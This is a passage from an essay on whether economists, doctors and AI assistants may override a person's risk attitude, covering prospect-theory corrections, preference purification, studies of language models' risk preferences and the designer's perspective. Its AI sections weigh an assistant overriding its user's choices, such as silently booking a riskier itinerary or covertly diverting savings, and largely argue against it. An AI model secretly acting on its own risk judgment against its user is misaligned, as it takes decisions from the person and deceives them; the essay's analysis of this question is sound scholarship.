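The correction reverses her choice whenever the chance of cure is between 71% and 90%. Near the bottom of that range, the adviser recommends a 29% risk of death to someone who would accept at most 10%. If she also sees her present life as something she could lose, correcting for loss aversion lowers the utility of her condition to about 0.65 and widens the range.

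The same method would advise some patients against gambles they want to take, because the 1992 function gives small chances more weight than their probability. Imagine a man so ill that he is indifferent between his condition and a treatment with a 10% chance of cure and a 90% chance of death. He would gladly take a treatment with a 15% chance of cure. But the function gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19, so the corrected utility of his condition is 0.19. The treatment's expected utility is only 0.15, so the adviser would tell him to refuse it.

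These results depend on the weighting function fitting the patient. Tversky and Kahneman estimated theirs from choices between gambles for money. Suppose the woman with the chronic condition is risk-neutral and finds her illness mild, so that its true utility is 0.90. Their function would still lower it to 0.71, and her doctor might recommend a treatment with a 75% chance of cure, which is worse for her even by expected utility. Infante and colleagues describe a version of the method that avoids this by estimating the weights from the patient's own answers. That helps only if prospect theory describes her well, and Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, conclude that the theory would have to explain their experimental data much better before anyone should rely on it.

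### Measuring a value and acting on it

Half of the correction has a good argument behind it. Health services use utilities from surveys to compare how much benefit they can buy for different groups of patients. If the chronic condition has a utility of 0.90, curing it for ten years is worth one year of healthy life, but if its utility is 0.71, the cure is worth 2.9 years. The patient held out for a 90% chance of cure partly because she is cautious about dying. An analyst who ignores this will conclude that she doesn't much mind being ill, and patients like her may then lose out to others.

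Someone who holds the third-component view can agree with this. With r(p) = p², for example, Buchak's formula would put the condition at 0.81.

The contested half comes afterwards, when the analyst discards the probability weights he used to find the utility. If he kept them, the treatment with an 85% chance of cure would score 0.65, against 0.71 for the condition, and he would advise the patient to refuse the treatment, as she wants to.

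Bleichrodt and colleagues discard the weights because they think people ought to maximise expected utility. But none of the patient's choices in the table conflicts with expected utility theory, because a person who gave her condition a utility of 0.90 and maximised expected utility would make all of them. An economist would need to see more of her choices to find an inconsistency, and finding one wouldn't prove that her utility is 0.71.

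Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, grants most of what the method assumes: that expected utility theory is the right standard, that prospect theory describes people accurately, and that it is generally acceptable to help people pursue their own goals better. But she doubts that prospect theory's utilities measure what the method's supporters intend, and she objects that the correction imposes risk neutrality. Expected utility theory can represent caution only in the utilities, so an economist who removes caution from the utilities before averaging them leaves it out of the calculation entirely.

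### The error-free chooser

The method belongs to a wider programme in economics called *preference purification*. Its supporters treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and use the reconstructed preferences to measure her welfare. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes each person has an "inner rational agent" who reasons without error and has complete and consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology distorts this agent's choices.

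They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several suppliers sell the same energy, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever she thinks of them. Most preferences can't be checked against an independent ranking like this. In an experiment that Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to double its price, but an economist can't tell from this which price to correct.

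Infante and colleagues also imagine a SuperReasoner, who has perfect attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe picks whichever of the cake and the fruit is more prominent. SuperReasoner knows everything about the pleasure of eating the cake and the health benefits of the fruit. If this still doesn't settle which is better for him, he breaks no rule of reasoning by picking the more prominent one, as Joe does. The example works for risk too. A flawless reasoner with the patient's temperament would know exactly what a 10% risk of death means, but she couldn't calculate how much that risk should count against a likely cure.

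The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues, who had criticised his 2012 book among other works. In the book, he defines a preference as a person's ranking of options once she has considered everything she thinks relevant. Preferences in this sense resemble judgments, so they can be mistaken. Economists who use them as evidence of well-being therefore have reason to correct the distorted ones. In his reply, Hausman distinguishes three criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that economists have little evidence of what they are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences for them. He questions all three and adds that his own view differs from the behavioural economists' view.

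On Hausman's account, the inner agent seems unnecessary, because a person can make a wrong judgment without having a perfect judge inside them. A proofreader can correct an author's spelling without supposing that she had a faultless version in her head. But the proofreader needs a dictionary, and an economist who corrects the patient needs a comparable authority on how much weight a 10% risk of death deserves.

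Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that purification doesn't need an inner agent, since purified preferences could simply be the ones a person ought to have, given everything she wants. But she objects that more than one set may qualify. Many people have no settled attitude to risk, and expected utility theory requires them to become consistent but doesn't specify how. Someone with Maurice's Allais preferences could become either bolder or more cautious, and Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact about him determines which change would be truer to his attitude. In that case, there is also no fact about which choice serves him better until he makes up his mind. Yet if the larger prize is worth twice as much to Maurice as the smaller, an economist who discards his weights will tell him to give up the sure million.

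Infante and colleagues recount that the statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its classic forms in 1954, had the typical Allais preferences when he first saw the problem, with prizes of 500,000 and 2.5 million dollars. He found it intolerable to hold views that conflicted with his own axioms. He set the gambles out ticket by ticket and concluded, in line with the Sure-Thing Principle, that only the first eleven tickets mattered. He kept his preference for the sure 500,000 and changed the other one, which made him more consistently cautious. An economist who had inferred from Savage's other choices that the larger prize was worth twice as much to him would instead have changed his preference for the sure 500,000.

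### Judging people by their own attitudes

An economist could instead measure a person's risk attitude and use it to judge what is good for her. For the patient with the chronic condition, a treatment with an 85% chance of cure would then count as a loss of about 0.06 relative to her condition, because it would be judged by her own weights rather than by the corrected figures, which make it a gain of 0.14.

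Harrison and Ross (2018), in *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures*, argue that the problem of paternalism remains even when economists use people's own attitudes to risk. Some writers hope to avoid it by replacing *nudging*, which steers people by changing how their options appear, with *boosting*, which improves their general skills so that they can choose better for themselves. Harrison and Ross think this distinction fails in an example about investment choices. Economists can now attribute preferences to people in such fine detail that it is implausible that people have them consciously in mind. This makes it hard to tell whether an adviser is helping an investor pursue her own preferences or steering her according to a model of them. Harrison and Ross conclude that economists must make an ethical judgment about each case in its context.

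The patient may be in a similar position. She would recognise her refusal of the 85% treatment as her own, but the figure of 0.65 is an economist's description of how she chooses. If her answers came partly from guessing, as many answers in lottery experiments seem to, he would be preserving a mistake by following them.

Thoma points to a more cautious approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They rank one option above another only if the person's choices between them agree across contexts, excluding choices that rest on an identifiable mistake such as a false belief. Suppose the patient is indifferent between her condition and a treatment with a 90% chance of cure when an interviewer asks one way, but the figure is 80% when he asks another way. A treatment with a 95% chance is then better for her than her condition, and one with a 75% chance is worse. Between 80% and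 90%, the economist can't rank the two and has no grounds for saying that she chose wrongly. Thoma notes that this approach can still guide policy, such as the choice of default options in pension plans, but that many practitioners are unfamiliar with it.

### Neutrality built into the measures

Health economists more often impose risk neutrality without correcting anyone's choices. They usually get the quality weights for quality-adjusted life-years from questions that involve no risk. In a *time trade-off*, they ask how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with a certain condition, and an answer of seven gives the condition a weight of 0.7. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes the standard gamble, which does involve risk, as popular in theory but less common in practice. With riskless questions, people's caution about death can't make an illness look mild.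 But analysts then rank treatments by the average number of quality-adjusted years, so people's attitudes to risk don't affect the ranking either.

Suppose a health service has to fund either Treatment 1 or Treatment 2 for 10,000 people like the cautious patient. Treatment 1 shortens each life by 2 years, a total loss of 20,000 years. Treatment 2 has an expected total loss of 18,000 years, and if the patients' results are independent, the actual total is almost certain to stay below 20,000. An analyst who compares only expected life-years will recommend Treatment 2, even if all 10,000 patients would have chosen Treatment 1. The analyst may never mention risk attitudes, because averaging years of life looks like arithmetic rather than a choice of attitude to risk.

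The official has a reason for risk neutrality that a doctor with one patient lacks, because the gambles average out across the whole group. They don't do so for individual patients, about 1,000 of whom will lose 18 years. If he thinks the total matters most, he can defend Treatment 2 on that ground, which makes his policy a case of what Thoma calls the required policy. But he can't also claim to be giving the patients what they would have chosen.

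Cost-benefit analysts face the same choice outside medicine. They can measure people's preferences between the risky prospects that different policies would create, which takes account of people's caution about risk. Or they can score each possible outcome and average the scores, as they do with life-satisfaction surveys, which ignores that caution.

Decision trees and other common tools for analysing treatment choices in clinical medicine are based on expected utility. Makins observes that when patients are not risk neutral, researchers typically treat this as a problem for measuring utilities with the standard gamble, and less often ask whether decisions should reflect it.

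### What would justify a correction?

An economist who discards the patient's weights and says he is serving her own values has to assume the version of the quasi-epistemic view on which risk neutrality is the only correct attitude. If the desire view is right, his figures omit her desire to avoid a substantial chance of death. If the third-component view is right, he may represent her values accurately, but he replaces her way of pursuing them with one that is no more rational.

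The simplest justification for overruling the patient's refusal would be that she has a false belief about the odds. According to Infante and colleagues, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin look for such beliefs by studying people's choices between gambles for money, and work out what a person would have chosen with correct beliefs. Suppose the patient is as willing to bet 100 dollars on the treatment working for a stranger as on drawing a winning ticket when 85 out of 100 tickets win. She then correctly believes that the treatment has an 85% chance of success, and this method gives no reason to overrule her.

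The economist could also appeal to a mistake that the patient herself would recognise. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose their corrected utilities only for cases where interactive sessions to remove biases aren't possible. In such a session, an interviewer shows the patient where her answers conflict and lets her reconsider. If she decides that a 75% chance of cure would be enough, her doctor can rely on that answer instead of the correction. If she understands the conflict and still insists on 90%, the doctor has evidence that the correction would misrepresent her.

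A doctor can't hold that conversation with an unconscious patient, so he would need to know how people like her usually revise their answers. The experiments on understanding give little reason to expect her to stop preferring the safer option once she grasped the odds. If such patients did generally become bolder on reflection, that could justify replacing her 90% with the figure they tended to settle on. It would justify the full correction only if that figure were near 71%, the point at which the treatment and her condition have the same expected utility.

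## Which answer lets an AI assistant override a person's risk attitude?

A doctor whose patient is unconscious has to guess how the patient would revise her answers, but an AI assistant that books flights, buys insurance or invests savings for someone can usually ask that person. Although these assistants can increasingly carry out a whole task without supervision, people still seem to want a say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that participants would let an AI do substantial parts of a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision.

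A traveller can face a choice like the one between the two treatments. A slow itinerary will certainly get her in two hours late. A fast one will get her in on time unless she misses a tight connection, which has a 10% chance of happening and would make her 18 hours late. The fast itinerary makes her 1.8 hours late on average, 12 minutes less than the slow one. She minds every hour equally, but with r(p) = p² she rates the fast itinerary as badly as a certain delay of 3.42 hours, so she would book the slow one. If her assistant books the fast one without her agreement, it overrides her risk attitude.

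### What each view permits

| View of her caution | What the assistant may override | What someone must show first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A desire about chances | Her caution, where a stronger wish of hers conflicts with it | That she ranks the other wish higher |
| A way of pursuing her ends | Her way of choosing, where she has left the choice open | That she has given no instruction and doesn't mind how others choose for her |
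| A mistake about the odds | The wrong figure, by telling her the right one | That she was relying on the wrong figure |
| A mistake about means, by her own standard | Single choices that conflict with a plan she prefers | How many similar gambles she faces, and that she accepts the plan |
| A mistake because only neutrality is rational | Nothing on this ground alone | That neutrality is required, and that others may overrule an informed but irrational choice |

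If the traveller dislikes running a risk of getting stranded, the fast itinerary goes against her wishes, just as a hotel room above a nightclub would if she wanted quiet. An assistant whose job is to get her what she wants has no more reason to ignore her dislike of risk than her wish for quiet. It might still book the fast itinerary if she had also said that she must be home before her daughter's bedtime. Two of her wishes would then conflict, and the assistant would need to find out which matters more to her. If it overrode her wishes and she caught her connection, that wouldn't justify the override, since nobody knew she would catch it when the assistant made the booking.

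On the third-component view, the fast itinerary serves her goal, which is to lose as little time as possible, so any objection to it has to rest on her autonomy or her instructions. Suppose she has typed "no tight connections" into her settings. Whoever runs the assistant has agreed to act for her on that condition and must keep to it, whether it expresses a desire, a policy or a superstition.

If a traveller writes only "get me to Lisbon by Friday", the third-component view leaves the assistant more room than the desire view does. She may be glad to have someone less cautious book a 40-minute connection. The assistant can ask once, at the start, whether she wants it to choose as she would or to pick the journey that is shortest on average. A booking that follows her answer doesn't override her, so the extra room matters mainly for choices too small to ask about.

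Now suppose she avoids the connection because she believes 19% of passengers miss it, while the airline's records show that 10% do. The assistant can simply tell her the correct figure. If she then switches to the fast itinerary, the assistant hasn't overridden her. If she still prefers the slow one, the false figure wasn't her only reason, and the assistant no longer has grounds for changing the booking.

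If she has made an error, the assistant has a reason to tell her about it before it has any reason to act against her choice. The assistant may be the one that is wrong. The 10% is an average over all passengers, and she may know that she walks slowly or will have two small children with her. She can mention this if the assistant tells her the figure, but not if it quietly rebooks her. Even if the assistant is right, the decision is still hers. An accountant who finds a mistake in a client's sums points it out, and doesn't move the client's money to match the corrected sums.

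An assistant could sometimes reasonably act before asking. The traveller may be on a flight and unreachable, with the fare about to double, when the assistant notices that she has asked for the wrong month. If it can cancel the new ticket for free, it should probably buy it and tell her when she lands. It can safely guess that she would agree to this, but it can rarely guess as safely how much risk she would accept.

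Thoma's argument gives the assistant another error to look for, which is judging small gambles one at a time. Over n trips, the fast itinerary saves 0.2n hours on average, while the traveller's risk function penalises the uncertainty by about 3.05√n hours if the series is long. The saving exceeds the penalty after roughly 230 trips. A consultant who flies every week makes that many in four or five years, but someone who flies twice a year never will. The assistant therefore can't tell from one booking whether the traveller is making this mistake.

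A developer who believes that only risk neutrality is rational could build an assistant that books everyone the journey with the shortest average travel time. Even if the developer were right about rationality, that wouldn't justify the design, because people are entitled to make foolish purchases with their own money. A shop assistant who thinks extended warranties are irrational may say so, but he can't cancel one that a customer has chosen to buy.

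### One booking, four explanations

Instead of asking questions, an assistant could learn from the traveller's past choices. Suppose it has seen her book the slow itinerary. At least four explanations fit that booking, and they recommend different things for her next trip and for her money:

| Why she booked the slow itinerary | Next trip, with a 10% chance of missing the connection | $40 for certain, or an even chance of $100 |
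| --- | --- | --- |
| She dislikes running a risk of a long delay | Slow | Her booking doesn't tell |
| She applies r(p) = p² to everything | Slow if the assistant copies her way of choosing, fast if it serves only her ends | $40 if it copies her, the gamble if it serves only her ends |
| She thinks 19% of passengers miss the connection | Fast, once she knows the right figure | Her booking doesn't tell |
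| An 18-hour delay is more than ten times as bad for her as a two-hour one | Slow | Her booking doesn't tell |

Seeing more of her choices would let the assistant rule out some of these explanations. For example, it could offer her a bet that pays 100 dollars if a stranger misses the same connection. If she values every dollar equally and believes the 19% figure, the bet is worth 19 dollars to her. If she knows the right figure and has r(p) = p², it is worth one dollar. But however many bets the assistant offered, it could not distinguish a cautious risk function from a pessimist's shifting beliefs.

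Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Behaviour alone doesn't separate what someone wants from the mistakes in her reasoning, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Even absurd explanations can fit the behaviour. A traveller who loved delays but always picked the worst way to get one would book the same flights as a traveller who hated delays and chose well.

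An assistant therefore needs some assumption that doesn't come from the choices themselves, for instance that people who have just read "10%" on a screen believe it. Even an assistant that correctly predicted every one of the traveller's bookings would reproduce her misreading of the odds along with her caution, and without such an assumption it couldn't tell the two apart.

### Representatives and tools

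*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), which OpenAI funded, is the most detailed study of these questions for AI. It contrasts two kinds of assistant. A *proxy agent* represents its user, as an executor represents the person who wrote the will, and it should copy her risk attitude. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to produce good results. Its developer sets its risk attitude or keeps it within narrow limits, and users choose between tools by their track records.

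Clatterbuck and colleagues connect the contrast between tools and proxies with the dispute about what risk attitudes are. If a person's risk attitude is only instrumental, an assistant can serve them well with a different one, which fits an assistant that acts as a tool, but if people value their risk attitudes intrinsically, the assistant should defer to them, which fits one that acts as a proxy.

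Whether an assistant may override a person's risk attitude depends only loosely on which view is right. Buchak holds the instrumental view and still thinks that people should defer to another person's risk attitude when they know it. Clatterbuck and colleagues say in a footnote that paternalism may be a worry on either view. Offering a menu of assistants can also be a form of deference. A traveller who picks the one labelled "cautious" gets roughly her own attitude, and the developer overrides her only if nothing on the menu comes close to it.

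Between full control by the user and full control by the developer, they list seven arrangements:

1. The assistant copies the user's risk attitude completely.
2. It copies her attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable.
3. It starts from a default and moves part of the way towards her.
4. It adopts the attitude that is common in her demographic group.
5. She chooses from a menu of assistants with fixed attitudes.
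6. The developer fixes an attitude for each kind of task, such as more caution with large sums.
7. The developer fixes one attitude for everything.

The amount of control a user has doesn't perfectly predict how likely the assistant is to override her risk attitude. The fourth arrangement is higher on the list than the menu, yet it would give a risk-tolerant woman a cautious assistant, without asking her, because women are more cautious on average. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this fails to treat people as individuals.

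Clatterbuck and colleagues favour off-the-shelf tools, partly because they doubt that anyone can measure a person's risk attitude precisely enough to build a good proxy. Experimenters usually measure it with hypothetical lotteries. In a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were more cautious with real money than they had been in hypothetical choices. They also grew more cautious as the real stakes rose, which their hypothetical choices had not predicted. Clatterbuck and colleagues also point out that the results of different lottery tasks agree poorly with one another.

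Plain questions did better in a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. People's stated willingness to take risks predicted their behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. Facts about their lives, such as whether they smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed, also predicted it. A single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in attitudes across areas such as health, driving and money, leaving a good deal specific to each area.

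Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five classes. For an international flight, an assistant would get the most cautious class to the airport six hours early and the boldest class one hour early. It could then adjust to how a user behaves when she travels, without applying what it learned to her pension. After a bad outcome, it might tell her that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask, "Do you still want us to make decisions like these?"

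That last question is the best part of the proposal, because it gives the user a chance to correct the assistant or herself. The rating doesn't, because someone who wrongly believes that most connections fail will say she is unwilling to take risks and end up in the same class as someone who knows the odds and is cautious.

### How well do language models match a person?

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their risk attitudes better by describing them or by making choices. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 similar choices themselves. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict the second set of choices.

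| What the model had to go on | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that the model wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Answers to two well-chosen lottery questions were enough to match people's written instructions. The gap seems to arise mostly because people struggle to put their preferences into words, since instructions written by the model did about as well as the choices. The differences are small, however. Giving the model all 13 choices made it nine points more accurate than giving it none, and a simple expected utility formula fitted to the same choices did as well as the model, at 75%. On the harder questions, the model with the choices was right 69% of the time.

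This is only partial evidence against preferring self-reports. Ellis and Huang predicted lottery choices from other lottery choices made in the same half-hour session. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that such choices are a poor guide to decisions about flights and pensions, and the experiment didn't test that. A paragraph of instructions about lotteries also differs from a rating of one's general willingness to take risks.

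People like Maurice, whose choices show Allais-type reversals, were the hardest to predict. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when predictions were based on instructions and by 2.6 points when they were based on choices. Participants also could not reliably tell which method suited them. Among those for whom the method made a difference, 56% delegated their decisions to the better agent, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

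When a model had both sources of information and they conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49%. So two assistants with the same information about the same person would act on different versions of her risk attitude. The version that better predicts her choices isn't always the one to follow. If she has written "be bolder than I usually am", her past choices show the caution she is trying to leave behind, and her instructions are closer to the risk attitude she endorses.

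An assistant with no information about its user uses the risk attitude its training produced. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that people's attitudes range widely, while those of the models cluster in a narrow band near the human average. It suggests that the clustering probably comes from training on the combined feedback of many people. Such a default would suit a typical user but override the attitudes of very cautious and very bold users. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they studied were risk-averse in an investment task, though to different degrees, and that the models' preferences were inconsistent across differently worded prompts. They also showed that further training can give a model a chosen risk attitude.

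Models respond to plain instructions about risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave three models an investor questionnaire after telling them to answer as a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking person. Their average risk scores were close to 10, close to 20 and in the high 30s, respectively. But the instruction also changed some answers about how long to invest. GPT gave bolder investors longer investment periods, Gemini gave the risk-seeking investor a short one, and Llama's answers about time hardly changed. A client who mentioned only risk could therefore get a different investment period from each model.

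Matching one person's risk attitude is harder than shifting a model up or down a scale. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, described 400 invented people to two small models and asked how each person felt about risk. One model classed 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse, and the other classed 90% of the women and 16% of the men that way. In a more complex series of gambles, the same models showed no significant differences between men and women or between age groups. Liu and colleagues treat agreement with known group patterns as a success in the simpler task, but it could easily be a failure for an assistant with an actual client, who, unlike an invented person, has a risk attitude to match.

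### What the designer sees

Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that a choice that is reasonable for the traveller, who sees one connection, may not be reasonable for the company that built her assistant, which sees hundreds of thousands. The *moral proxy problem* is her name for the question of whether an artificial agent acts for individual users or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once.

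One of Thoma's examples is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer has to decide how the system will handle, say, a hundred such cases. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so the cautious policy looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

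Designers may adopt the second view without noticing. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines a rational agent as one that maximises the expected value of its performance measure. If a developer follows this definition and scores an assistant by how few hours late travellers arrive, it will book tight connections for everyone. Thoma points out that this approach builds in risk neutrality, though few people in the field acknowledge it.

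The designer's perspective probably doesn't justify overriding travellers. Over 100,000 trips, the fast itinerary would save about 20,000 hours in total and strand about 10,000 people. The total matters to a rescue service, which exists to save as many lives as it can. But no traveller receives the total, and the minutes that strangers save don't compensate those who get stranded. Thoma makes the related point that not everyone gains from a common rule in these cases. Imposing risk neutrality changes only the choice made for each user, not the odds or outcomes they face, and a cautious user has no reason to welcome that change.

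The argument also requires the gambles to be independent. Missed connections are largely independent, except when a storm closes an airport. But if a million investment assistants all buy the same shares, their investments gain or lose value together, so their designer faces one enormous gamble instead of many small ones that average out.

Thoma leaves open whether AI assistants should act for their users or their designers. If they act for users, designers must knowingly accept worse overall results. If they act for designers, companies and governments gain control over choices that people used to make for themselves, and users have to live with the results of risks they wouldn't have taken. She considers liberal neutrality a promising reason to side with users where reasonable people differ about risk. Designers could do so by giving each assistant a risk setting that its user can change.

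### What advisers and developers must do

Financial advisers already work under rules about their clients' risk attitudes. The European Union's MiFID II directive requires a firm that recommends investments or manages a portfolio to ask about the client's risk tolerance and her ability to bear losses, and to recommend only what fits both. British regulators call the ability to bear losses *capacity for loss*. It is a fact about how badly a loss would damage her standard of living, rather than an attitude.

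Clatterbuck and colleagues cite figures from the broker Charles Schwab that illustrate how the two limits interact. Between 1970 and 2014, the largest loss was 14% for a conservative portfolio, 32.3% for a moderate one and 44.4% for an aggressive one. Suppose a client has 30,000 dollars and will need 20,000 of it for a house. Losses of those sizes would leave her with 25,800, 20,310 or 16,680 dollars. Her capacity for loss rules out the aggressive portfolio, however willing she is to take risks. If she can't tolerate a fall of more than a fifth, her risk tolerance also rules out the moderate one, even though she could afford the loss.

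An adviser therefore can't push a cautious client into shares because she is rich enough to take the risk. He may refuse a bold client's request, but refusing to recommend something is different from acting for her on a risk attitude she doesn't hold. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that an adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but the adviser doesn't have to help. The duty applies whether risk tolerance is a desire or a policy, so regulators have never had to decide which it is. Under the EU rules, a firm is still responsible when software gives the advice, and using an automated system doesn't reduce its duty.

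An assistant that books flights has no comparable legal duty, so how it treats a person's risk attitude depends heavily on the rules its developer writes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It tells Claude to lean towards a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person. It also has a rule against covertly failing to help, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't helping, though it needn't give its reasons.

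Under that rule, an assistant could decline to spend a person's savings on lottery tickets, but it couldn't put half the money in a savings account and let her believe it had all gone on tickets. The rule forbids secret overriding whether risk attitudes are part of a person's values or part of her reasoning. It protects a user less if she has said nothing about risk, because an assistant that follows its own default isn't withholding any help she requested.

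### Risks to other people

The case for deferring to a user's risk attitude is strongest when she alone bears the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that goes 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because its passenger is extremely averse to being late. We can justify stopping the car without showing that her attitude is mistaken or that it isn't really a desire. The pedestrians haven't agreed to be put at risk so that she can be on time, and deferring to her would mean overriding them.

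In Thoma's second example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person who is stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many human drivers would stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The designer's perspective is much more persuasive here than it was for missed connections, because the car's owner is safe either way and it isn't obvious that her attitude to risk should decide which risks strangers face.

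Caution can also harm other people. An assistant that reserves tables at five restaurants, so that its user has backups, protects the user but harms the restaurants and everyone they turn away. Some harms arise only when many assistants act alike. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that large numbers of risk-seeking agents could drive up prices and force cautious people to take risks they dislike in order to take part in a market, much as careful drivers have to speed up when the traffic around them is going too fast.

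Developers also have their own interests. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised, and a company that fears similar claims may refuse to sell an assistant that takes large risks with people's pensions. That fear is a reason to limit what the company offers and to tell customers about the limits, but not to secretly act on a risk attitude that differs from the customer's.

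Limits of this kind should apply to particular acts and leave the rest of a person's risk attitude alone. The passenger who dreads being late doesn't need a car that speeds, because her assistant can have the car come half an hour earlier.
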